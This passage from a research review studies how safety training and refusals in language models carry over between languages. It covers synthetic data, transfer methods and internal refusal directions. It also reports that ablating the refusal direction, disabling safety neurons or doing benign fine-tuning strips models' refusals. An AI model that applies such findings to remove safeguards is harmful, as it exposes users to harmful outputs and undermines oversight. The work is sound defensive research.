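Aakanksha and colleagues varied the kind of harm in the training data and kept the languages the same. They took 100 of the native speakers' prompts in each of six languages (English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic), half about global harms and half about local ones. They had a model rephrase these into 5,457 safety examples, roughly nine for every human prompt. They then trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, on these and 30,000 ordinary examples.

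Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced harmful replies by about 55% overall, with reductions in all six languages, including 79% in Arabic, 72% in Hindi and 32% in French. The researchers suggest that languages with little representation in the model's earlier training benefit most. If so, a label should reduce harm more in Hindi than in French, but the experiment treated all languages the same and didn't test shifting labels from French to Hindi.

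They then trained separate versions on global harms only, local harms only, and both. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Method and test prompts | Trained on global harms | Trained on local harms | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, local test | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning then DPO, local test | 10.7% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
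| Supervised fine-tuning, global test | 12.7% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning then DPO, global test | 12.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Before this training, the model gave harmful replies to about 26% of the local prompts and 36% of the global ones. Training on global harm labels alone cut harmful replies to local prompts by more than half. With DPO, training on local prompts worked better than training on global prompts in both local and global tests. Local prompts may teach the model more because the harm in them is harder to spot.

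However, a developer can't conclude from this that English labels protect against local harms in other languages. The global prompts were in all six languages, so the model was trained on global harms in Hindi before it was tested on local harms in Hindi. Aakanksha and colleagues also suggest that the number of safety examples may explain some of the differences in results between the training sets.

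The use of GPT-4 to judge harm is a further source of doubt. On a sample of prompts, native speakers judged 56.7% of the original model's replies and 30.5% of the DPO version's replies harmful, while GPT-4 judged 30.8% and 14.4% harmful. Both sets of judgments show a large improvement, but GPT-4 missed so many harmful replies that a three-point difference between training sets may not be real.

Harm in Javanese rose in the Qwen experiment, which counts against the paper's most hopeful conclusion, that no language has to improve at another's expense. In RefusEU, by contrast, every average fell far below its starting point, but the models began with no working refusals, so almost any safety training would have improved them.

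### Why classifier results may not carry over

Safety classifiers provide some of the strongest evidence of transfer. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) machine-translated 30,000 human-annotated English training examples and trained a small classifier on them. They trained the full version on 13 languages, and it covers 100. They also trained versions on a single language.

On Assamese, the version trained on Assamese scored an average F1 of 84.65, and the version trained on Hindi scored 83.91. On Sindhi, Hindi training did slightly better than Sindhi training, at 86.11 against 85.59. Across 15 Indian languages, Hindi training averaged 85.62 and Sindhi training 78.03. Hindi labels therefore seem more useful than Sindhi labels for the whole group, and nearly as useful as Assamese labels for Assamese.

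Similar scores do not prove that a Hindi label is as useful as an Assamese one. With tens of thousands of examples, a learning curve is usually almost flat, so training on even half as many Assamese examples might have given a score close to 84.65. With 300 labels, the scores could differ much more. The Assamese test prompts were also machine-translated, so they are a poor test of what only Assamese annotators could contribute.

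A classifier only has to recognise dangerous requests, while a chat model also has to refuse them in the user's language and still answer the harmless requests that follow. Hindi examples might teach a chat model to recognise a dangerous Assamese request without changing how it replies in Assamese. Refusal training also alters a model whose behaviour from earlier training can differ between languages, whereas the classifier learned its task from the beginning.

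The scores may also fail to reflect false alarms. On a test set with only harmful prompts, a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect F1, and some of the averaged test sets contain mostly or only harmful prompts. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the two sizes of the full classifier scored only 67 and 70. In refusal training, the same weakness would appear as over-refusal.

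In the RefusEU experiments, training the 8B model on English examples worked almost as well in Slovenian as training it on Slovenian examples, as the classifier results would suggest. But English-only training left the 70B model with a harm rate of 19.8% in Slovenian. The classifier results apply more directly to a developer who plans to put a classifier in front of the chat model.

### Harmless training afterwards

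A well-chosen allocation may lose its effect after a model is released, because companies often fine-tune released models for their own purposes. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects refusals. They used a model to write 1,000 harmless training examples, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on one language at a time, with three repetitions each, and tested them on 440 adversarial prompts in English and in the fine-tuning language.

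The effects were large and uneven. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 1B complied with 30% of the English prompts. This rose to 66% after English fine-tuning and 77% after Hindi fine-tuning. Its compliance in Portuguese rose from 18% to 60% after Portuguese fine-tuning, and to 43% even with a gentler training setting.

A single training run could move compliance in opposite directions in two languages. Fine-tuning in Hindi raised Llama 3.2 1B's compliance in English from 35% to 51% but lowered it in Hindi from 23% to 14%. Qwen3 0.6B's compliance in Hindi fell from 42% to 5%, but Hawkins and colleagues suspect that this model was getting worse overall, since it also answered fewer harmless prompts.

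Testing only in English can miss increases in harmful compliance after fine-tuning. English fine-tuning hardly changed how Gemma 3 4B handled English prompts, but Portuguese fine-tuning made the same model comply with four times as many adversarial prompts in Portuguese. Compliance could also change sharply while scores on a knowledge test stayed level, so general ability was not a guide to compliance. Translation errors don't seem to explain the pattern, except perhaps in Irish, where native speakers found 17% of the translations they checked to be inaccurate.

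In the notation $r_l(n; M, S)$, fine-tuning on harmless examples is a later part of the recipe $S$. A developer might choose $n$ so that harm rates are equal in English, Hindi and Portuguese, and a customer could make them unequal again by fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples. As with a new base model, an exact allocation is then less useful, and the developer has reason to set aside some evaluation labels in every important language for use after later training.

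The study does not show which allocation would survive best, because it started from released models and did not vary their safety training. More Portuguese labels at the start might or might not have protected Gemma's safety in Portuguese. The larger of the small models it tested mostly changed less, and models of the size that leading companies deploy may change even less.

### The experiments side by side

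The table covers the studies that trained on different languages or different kinds of harm. "Total held fixed" means that the runs compared used the same total number of training examples.

| Study | Labels | Total held fixed? | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnodębska and colleagues, four conditions | Synthetic | No, each language adds 2,889 | 12 European | Average harm of 2.1% to 3.5% on the 8B model; 0.5% with all languages and 5.1% with English only on the 70B model |
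| Krasnodębska and colleagues, single-language runs | Synthetic | Yes, but each run uses only one language | The same 12 | Average harm lowest after English training (2.5%) and highest after Latvian (20.8%) |
| Shen and colleagues | Human labels in English, machine-translated | Apparently, but only in the single-language runs | Five high-resource, five low-resource | Fine-tuning on all ten cut harm by 20 points in high-resource languages and 10 in low-resource ones |
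| Aakanksha and colleagues | Human prompts expanded by a model, with preferences from GPT-4 | Unclear; varies the kind of harm, not the division among languages | Six | Training on global harms also reduced local harms by more than half |
| Bansal and Mishra | Human labels in English, machine-translated | Apparently, in the single-language runs | Hindi, Assamese, Sindhi and others | A classifier trained on Hindi did about as well on Assamese and Sindhi as one trained on each |
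| Hawkins and colleagues | No safety labels; 1,000 harmless synthetic examples | Yes, 1,000 in one language per run | Nine | Compliance with adversarial prompts rose up to fourfold in some cases and fell in others |

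## Training methods that need few or no human labels in the target language

English labels protect Yoruba speakers better per dollar than Yoruba labels do when the transfer coefficient exceeds the price of an English label divided by the price of a Yoruba one, which was one third in the earlier example. Some training methods are meant to raise the coefficient by teaching the model to behave in Yoruba as it already does in English. Others use language models to write the Yoruba data, so a label costs almost nothing. If either approach works, a developer may need few human labels in Yoruba for training and could spend the money on checking the models' output.

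### Machine-made prompts in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues built their dataset, MSafeTemp, from 2,500 harmful English prompts. For each prompt and each of 44 languages, the process works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, replaces the words that make the prompt harmful with labelled gaps. A request for a message urging students to bully a classmate becomes a request for a message urging [target group] to join in [harmful activity] against [victim].
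2. Gemma translates this template and writes two paraphrases of it.
3. Gemma fills the gaps in the target language in five ways for each version, which gives up to 15 harmful prompts.
4. It also fills the gaps with harmless content, which gives benign prompts with nearly the same wording.
5. Where the template allows, it fills the gaps with local groups, events or institutions. These come from a "cultural card", a list that Gemma wrote for each language and Google's Gemini checked.

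Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the templates, translations and finished prompts. It rejected about half of the benign candidates and found local names suitable for only 28% of the templates. The process produced about 1.8 million prompts. The researchers kept every version of 500 of the English prompts for testing, so that no version of a test prompt appears in training. They also put 200 prompts from HarmBench, a public English test set, through the same process in 60 languages.

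No step requires a human label in the target language. The researchers reviewed cultural cards by hand only in a few languages they knew.

They then tested eight open models on the 60-language set. The table gives harm and over-refusal rates in percent. "English template" means English prompts that went through the same process as the translated ones.

| Model | Original English | English template | Translated | Localized | Over-refusal |
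|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |

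Olmo-3.1 answered none of the original English prompts harmfully, but its harm rate was 13.7% after translation. Llama-3.3's harm rate fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. Part of that fall comes from the template, since Llama's rate was already 8.0% on the templated English prompts. The English figures are also imprecise because they rest on 200 original prompts. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's 13.0% runs from 8.5% to 18.0%.

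Localized prompts produced lower harm rates than translated ones in every model except Apertus-8B, although the difference was tiny in some. Local names fitted only some of the templates, so this doesn't show that local harms are easier to refuse. In a fairer comparison that changed only the names, Apertus-8B had a harm rate of 11.2% with generic names and 13.1% with local ones, while Olmo-3.1 had 14.0% with generic names and 13.3% with local ones.

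Neuwinger and colleagues argue that local names change which requests succeed, even if they don't change how many. Of the failures that occurred with only one kind of name, about 45% occurred only with local names. This is weak evidence that local names reveal a distinct kind of failure, because two equally effective sets of generic names would also divide such failures about equally, and the study found that models often fail on some fillings of a template and not on others.

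### Results of training on the synthetic prompts

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several models on refusals and helpful answers that Gemma generated, mixed with ordinary instruction data that supplied about three quarters of the training signal. They then applied DPO to each fine-tuned model's own replies. The table shows three models before and after both stages. The harm rates are for translated prompts, and the mathematics score is the percentage of school problems answered correctly.

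| Model | Harm, 43 trained languages | Harm, 16 held-out languages | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

The average harm rate in the held-out languages ended at most 1.2 points above the average in the trained languages. For Apertus, Zulu and Hausa account for most of that gap. Its harm rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, while the other 14 held-out languages ended at 1.4% on average. Many of those 14 have a close relative among the training languages, such as Galician (Spanish and Portuguese), Bosnian (Croatian and Serbian) and Urdu (Hindi). A developer could reasonably expect good results in another language with such a relative, but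 not in every African language.

Training data in a language did not guarantee improvement either. Olmo's harm rate in Amharic, a training language, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%.

The training also made all three models worse at mathematics, and Olmo refused seven times as many harmless prompts as before. Olmo's over-refusal rate had been even higher before the DPO stage, at 28.4%. After fine-tuning, Apertus rarely gave harmful answers that the researchers could contrast with refusals, so 91% of its DPO examples concerned harmless prompts, where it still had much more to learn.

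### Matching the preference gap in English

MSafeTemp supplies prompts and responses in each training language. Other methods use less data and rely more on what the model already does in English. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from the gap between how probable the model finds a safe reply and how probable it finds a harmful one. For a prompt $x$ in language $l$, with safe reply $y_+$ and harmful reply $y_-$, the gap is

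$$G_l(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y_+|}\log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_-|}\log \pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a reply in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Dividing by length prevents a long harmful reply from seeming improbable merely because it is long. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Because $e^{1.58} \approx 4.9$ and $e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$, the typical token of a safe reply was nearly five times as probable as that of a harmful reply in English, but hardly more probable in Swahili. Languages with smaller gaps generally had higher harm rates.

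MPO trains the model to have the same gap in the target language as in English:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\, G_l(\theta) - G_{\text{en}}^{\text{ref}}\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h_{\text{en}} - h_{\text{en}}^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2\Big]$$

$G_{\text{en}}^{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the gap. The second term keeps $h_{\text{en}}$, the model's internal representation of an English prompt, close to what it was before training. DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two replies, whereas MPO stops once the gap reaches its target, which should make MPO less sensitive to badly translated examples.

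The procedure is short:

1. Take 100 English preference pairs from an existing dataset.
2. Machine-translate them into six languages.
3. Measure the English gap for each pair with the frozen copy.
4. Train the model to reproduce that gap in the translations.

MPO requires no human work in the target languages. On MultiJail, it reduced Llama 3.1's average harm rate from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO on the same data reduced it to 14.7%. In Swahili, DPO lowered the rate only from 37.8% to 37.1%, while MPO lowered it to 10.8%.

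However, Zhao and colleagues count any reply other than a relevant refusal as a failure, even one that is merely irrelevant. Neuwinger and colleagues retested the public MPO version of Llama 3.1 with another judge, counting only harmful answers, and found a harm rate outside English of 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the original model. The two tests cover somewhat different languages, but the contrast suggests that much of MPO's gain came from turning irrelevant replies into proper refusals, which helps users but does little to reduce harm.

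### Making representations of translated prompts agree

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, add a consistency term to ordinary safety training in one language. A model represents a prompt internally as a vector, a long list of numbers. The added term penalises the model when the vectors for translations of the same prompt point in different directions. For English and Swahili, a simple penalty of this kind would be

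$$1 - \cos(h_{\text{en}}, h_{\text{sw}})$$

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Training therefore has two parts, which take place in the same update:

1. Teach the model to refuse in one language with an existing method such as DPO.
2. Move its representations of the translated prompts into line with one another.

If refusal depends on the direction of the vector, it should carry over to the other languages. The method requires translated prompts but no responses in low-resource languages. Bu and colleagues report that it improves safety across several models and generalization between languages, with limited loss of usefulness. Related methods train only the neurons or pathways that several languages share, so they depend on evidence about where refusal happens inside the model.

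### Self-distillation

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses a single model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives extra help that makes a safe reply more likely, and the student learns to give the same reply without it. For a harmful request in Bengali, the steps are:

1. Give the student only the Bengali request.
2. Give a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, the Bengali request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali.
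3. Let the student write a reply (the on-policy version) or let the teacher write it (the off-policy version).
4. At each token of that reply, compare the probabilities that teacher and student assign to every possible next token.
5. Adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde w_t \sum_{v} p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}\right]$$

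where $T$ is the length of the reply, $v$ runs over all possible tokens at step $t$, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The inner sum is zero when they agree. The weight $\tilde w_t$ is large when the teacher is confident but the student gives the teacher's preferred token a low probability. At the start of a reply, for instance, the teacher might be sure of a word that begins a refusal while the student is about to comply.

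The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. The table shows MultiJail averages for the six held-out languages (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese), as well as separate results for Swahili.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: six held-out languages | Llama 3 8B: Swahili | Qwen-3-8B: six held-out languages | Qwen-3-8B: Swahili |
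|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 69.5% | 27.0% | 94.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.5% | 50.8% | 25.2% | 96.2% |
| MPO | 12.1% | 14.9% | 17.5% | 72.4% |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | 4.2% | 6.0% | 15.1% | 63.8% |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 2.5% | 4.1% | 15.2% | 67.6% |

Llama's results are very good for languages with no training data. The figures again count invalid replies as harmful, which matters most for Qwen in Swahili, where 57.1 points of the 63.8% after off-policy training were invalid replies and only 6.7 were unsafe. The very high rates before training and after ordinary fine-tuning may also consist largely of replies that made no sense. Methods that transfer refusals cannot make up for a model's inability to write Swahili.

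The study puts the cost of response data at \$1,200 for preference training, \$650 for supervised fine-tuning and nothing for self-distillation. These figures cover only the text generated by GPT-4o, not the prompts, which came from XSafety, whose makers had already paid for proofreading. A developer who adds Wolof would still have to pay for good Wolof prompts, because poor translations can weaken the training, as the study acknowledges.

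Self-distillation also depends on a model that is already safe in English. Llama-3.3 failed most often in English, so English would have been a poor language to distill from. MPO and consistency training appear to have the same dependence, and all three methods can transfer over-refusal from English along with appropriate refusals.

### Whether human labels beyond English are still worth buying

Results in held-out languages suggest that a developer could stop buying human labels outside English. Neuwinger and colleagues used no human labels for training in any other language, yet average harm rates in 16 languages without training data fell to between 2.1% and 3.3%, depending on the model. The conclusion is plausible for requests that people everywhere recognise as harmful. But language models wrote and checked nearly everything in the experiment, so mistakes they share could go unnoticed.

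GPT-OSS-120B selected the training prompts, and another model from the same family judged the test results. The researchers had two judges from a different family reassess 5,000 replies, and their agreement with the main judge on harmful prompts was only moderate (kappa of 0.40 and 0.46). The main judge was stricter, and all three found that training greatly reduced harm. The general result therefore seems sound, but a difference of one or two points between languages is much less certain.

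The tests also resemble the training data, because the same templates, generator and filters produced both. On tests from other sources, the gains were smaller or absent. PolyTox measures how often a model produces toxic text in several languages. After both stages of training, the score improved from 7.0 to 5.7 for Olmo but worsened from 4.7 to 5.8 for Apertus and from 4.4 to 6.1 for Llama. On the prompts that native speakers wrote for Aakanksha and colleagues, harm rates fell to 0.5% or less in all three models, but they had started no higher than 2.1%. The drop is encouraging, but such low rates leave little room to show whether native labels would have done better.

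Local harms are a more fundamental problem, because every MSafeTemp prompt keeps the scenario of an English prompt, even when it contains local names. The process can insert a Ukrainian slur into a request to monitor people online, but it cannot produce a prompt about a kind of abuse that is missing from the 2,500 English prompts. Each prompt also keeps the English original's category of harm, although a local name can make a request more serious. The transfer methods have a similar limit, since their prompts are translations and English is their standard of correct behaviour.

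When human raters checked the data, they endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. They called 19% of the benign labels wrong and were unsure about or skipped the rest. A model learns from these disputed prompts where to stop refusing. If a harmful prompt is labeled "benign", the model may learn to comply with it unless a later filter removes the answer.

The check also left out languages such as Zulu, Hausa and Amharic, where it would have been most useful. It covered ten European languages and Chinese, and only one of these, Bosnian, was among the 16 held-out languages. Raters endorsed 158 of 160 labels in English and German but only 71% of labels in the other nine languages, counting skipped items as not endorsed.

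No study seems to have shown whether native annotation or synthetic data works better for the same money. Synthetic data are so cheap that a native label would have to be far more useful to compete on common harms. The \$1,200 that the self-distillation study reports for synthetic preference data would pay for only 100 hours of human checking at *PolyGuard*'s rate of \$12 an hour. But more synthetic data of this kind would add nothing for a local harm that no English prompt describes.

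There is therefore a good case for using most human labels outside English to check synthetic data rather than to produce training data from scratch. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of benign labels that are wrong in each language, with a standard error of three percentage points. If the true share is around 19%, this takes about 170 judgments per language, or 7,500 for all 44 languages in MSafeTemp. Raters in the human check had about 45 seconds per prompt. At that pace and \$12 an hour, the judgments would cost about \$1,100, excluding the cost of recruiting and training the raters.

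Native speakers who only check prompts will miss harms missing from the generator's output. Some of them would also have to write new scenarios, which models could then expand into many variants. To find out whether this works better than spending the same money on native training data, a developer would need a test made without the generator or the native annotators.

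## Evidence from inside models on why refusal carries over or fails to

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to recognise the request as harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The difference affects how to spend a label budget. A model that already recognises harm in Yoruba may need only a few labelled examples to learn to refuse, while one that doesn't may need many more, or more ordinary Yoruba text. The reply alone doesn't show which failure occurred, so researchers have tried to distinguish the two by examining what happens inside the model.

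### Directions and probes

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces activations, a list of several thousand numbers. One can picture this list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. If harmful prompts tend to lie in one region of the space and harmless prompts in another, the line from the centre of the harmless group to the centre of the harmful group defines a direction:

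$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

Here $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and $h(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$. The score $s(x)$ measures how far the prompt lies along the direction.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations without changing the model. For example, it might classify a prompt as harmful when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. To test whether an English direction also works in Swahili, researchers score Swahili prompts with it and check whether the harmful ones score higher. They often report the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

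A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen or weaken the activations along the direction while the model runs and see whether it refuses more or less often.

### A direction shared by many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to make the PolyRefuse dataset. When they suppressed the refusal direction derived from English prompts, models from several families almost stopped refusing in the other languages too. Suppressing directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. Refusal in these languages therefore seems to depend on a common mechanism, which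 safety labels in any of them might strengthen.

The claim covers only languages in which the model already refuses reliably. In Yoruba, the one clearly low-resource language in the set, the three main models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful prompts, compared with less than 10% in English. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

They attribute the remaining gap between languages to greater overlap between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but their figures for Yoruba fit this poorly. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tighter and more distinct clusters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5 7B also had a higher score in Yoruba than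 in German. Something other than overlap probably caused most of the failures in Yoruba, at least in these two models.

### Recognising harm without refusing

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones, and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In the low-resource languages, Gemma refused 70.3% but Qwen only 28.8%. Some of the replies that weren't refusals were harmless, since garbled or irrelevant replies also count as failures to refuse.

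A direction calculated from the ten high-resource languages also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them. However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along this direction, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses.

Moving the refusal threshold can correct a shift in scores, but not the overlap in the earlier danger-score example. There, the model refused prompts that scored above zero, and both error rates rose from 2.3% in English to 16% in a language it understood less well. Moving the threshold could lower one error rate only by raising the other. Suppose instead that all the English scores shift down by two, so harmful prompts average 0 and harmless ones −4. With the threshold still at zero, the model answers half of the harmful prompts and refuses almost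 no harmless ones. Moving the threshold to −2 brings both error rates back to 2.3%.

Aziz and colleagues' averages look more like a shift, since the models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. But in Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. An AUC of 0.85 also leaves considerable overlap. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, even the best threshold misclassifies about 23% of each kind. The study shows that the models seldom lack information about harm, but overlap probably causes some of the failures too, so the title goes further than the evidence.

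### A weak English signal in African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA, starts from English questions that a model should decline to answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these questions, then rewrote them to suit local settings, so each harmful question has a literal and a localised version.

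They measured how much of the English signal remains in another language:

$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{l}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

Here $r_l$ is the average activation for harmful prompts in language $l$ minus the average for harmless ones. The result is 100% if harmful prompts move the activations as far along the English direction as they do in English, and negative if they move the activations in the opposite direction. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the result was below 10% for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, which was at about 27%, out of 12 combinations. Literal and localised prompts gave nearly parallel directions, so local wording does not seem to be the main cause of the low results.

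A language can retain little of the English signal and still have a high AUC, because the AUC also depends on how much scores vary among harmful prompts and among harmless ones. Suppose the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts are 10 points apart in English and 0.8 apart in Hausa, so Hausa retains 8% of the signal. If the Hausa scores in each group have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the AUC is still about 0.97.

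This cannot explain the negative results, though. Oppong and colleagues report a retained signal of −7.4% for literal Amharic prompts in Llama, so harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found an AUC well above chance in every language, including Amharic, which would normally require harmful prompts to score higher. The studies seem to disagree, perhaps because they used different prompts, examined different layers and calculated the direction from different languages. Models also split Amharic words into many small fragments, which Oppong and colleagues think distorts their measurements. Their evidence is correlational, because they did not test whether changing the activations changed refusals.

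### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added the English refusal direction to the activations of Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the share of harmful prompts the model complied with before and after this change, along with the silhouette score.

| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
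| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.065 |

The English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but not in Bashkir or Tajik, though compliance in Tajik still fell by 49 percentage points. Aziz and colleagues found that lower-resource languages need a stronger push along the direction, so the push may have been too weak in Tajik. A stronger push might also make the model refuse harmless Tajik requests, an effect that these compliance rates don't measure.

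Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts did not reliably affect refusal in any language, including their own. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction was closest to the English one at layers after the one tested, so a study that examines a single layer can miss part of the signal. The one-sided transfer resembles the RefusEU experiments, where English training protected Latvian much better than Latvian training protected English.

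Taken together, the four studies suggest that languages in which the model already refuses well share a mechanism, and that the connection to that mechanism is weaker in Tajik or Amharic and varies from model to model. They do not establish whether harmful Amharic prompts produce any activation along the English direction.

### Calibrating with a few examples

If a language's scores have mainly shifted, a few examples may be enough to find the right threshold. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource prompts, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. While the model ran, they pushed it towards refusing prompts the classifier flagged as harmful and towards answering the rest. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused, in percentage points, averaged over the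 six low-resource languages.

| Model | No intervention | High-resource examples only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma gained most of the improvement without any target-language examples. Llama got worse without them and much better with them.

The researchers also tested whether examples from one low-resource language could replace examples from another. They trained the classifier on data from the high-resource languages and one low-resource language, then measured its F1 in that low-resource language and in the others.

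| Model | Same language | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

In Gemma, Swahili examples would seem to help refusal in Yoruba about as much as Yoruba examples do. This suggests that the transfer coefficient between low-resource languages is near 1 in Gemma and lower in Llama. A developer using Gemma could then buy a few labels in whichever of these languages is cheapest.

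The ratio of two F1 scores is not a transfer coefficient, because every classifier had also learned from high-resource examples. Those may have been enough for Gemma, in which case the Swahili examples would have added almost nothing in either language. Estimating the coefficient would require comparing how much F1 in Yoruba rises per added Swahili example and per added Yoruba example.

As with the CREST classifiers, the evidence about refusal training is indirect, because recognising a harmful prompt doesn't guarantee a refusal. The classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the harmful prompts that Qwen still failed to refuse after the intervention, but only 6% of those that Gemma failed to refuse. Better calibration could therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but only a minority of Qwen's.

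### Shared safety neurons and pathways

To find the parts of a model that produce refusals, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched for neurons that matter for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. A neuron here is a single row or column of the model's attention weights. The researchers call the neurons that English shares with another language "shared safety neurons".

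Disabling the safety neurons that other languages share with English raised the average harm rate outside English from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3 8B on AdvBench-x, a translated test set. Disabling random neurons had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that other languages rely strictly on the shared neurons, but their figures suggest a partial dependence. Disabling all of each language's safety neurons raised the average harm rate, with English included, by 37 points in Llama and 26 in Qwen3.

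In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to pathways, which link safety neurons in one layer to those in the next. Both groups then trained only the English safety neurons or pathways, which make up less than 1% of each model's parameters. They used about 800 harmful English prompts with safe replies, and translations of both. The table compares average harm rates across several languages after this training and after training on the English examples alone.

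| Study and model | Test set | Before training | English only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench-x | 7.8% | 42.9% | 0.3% |
| | MultiJail | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | AdvBench-x | 15.6% | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| | MultiJail | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench-x | 30.2% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
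| | MultiJail | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| Miao and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench-x | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| | MultiJail | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
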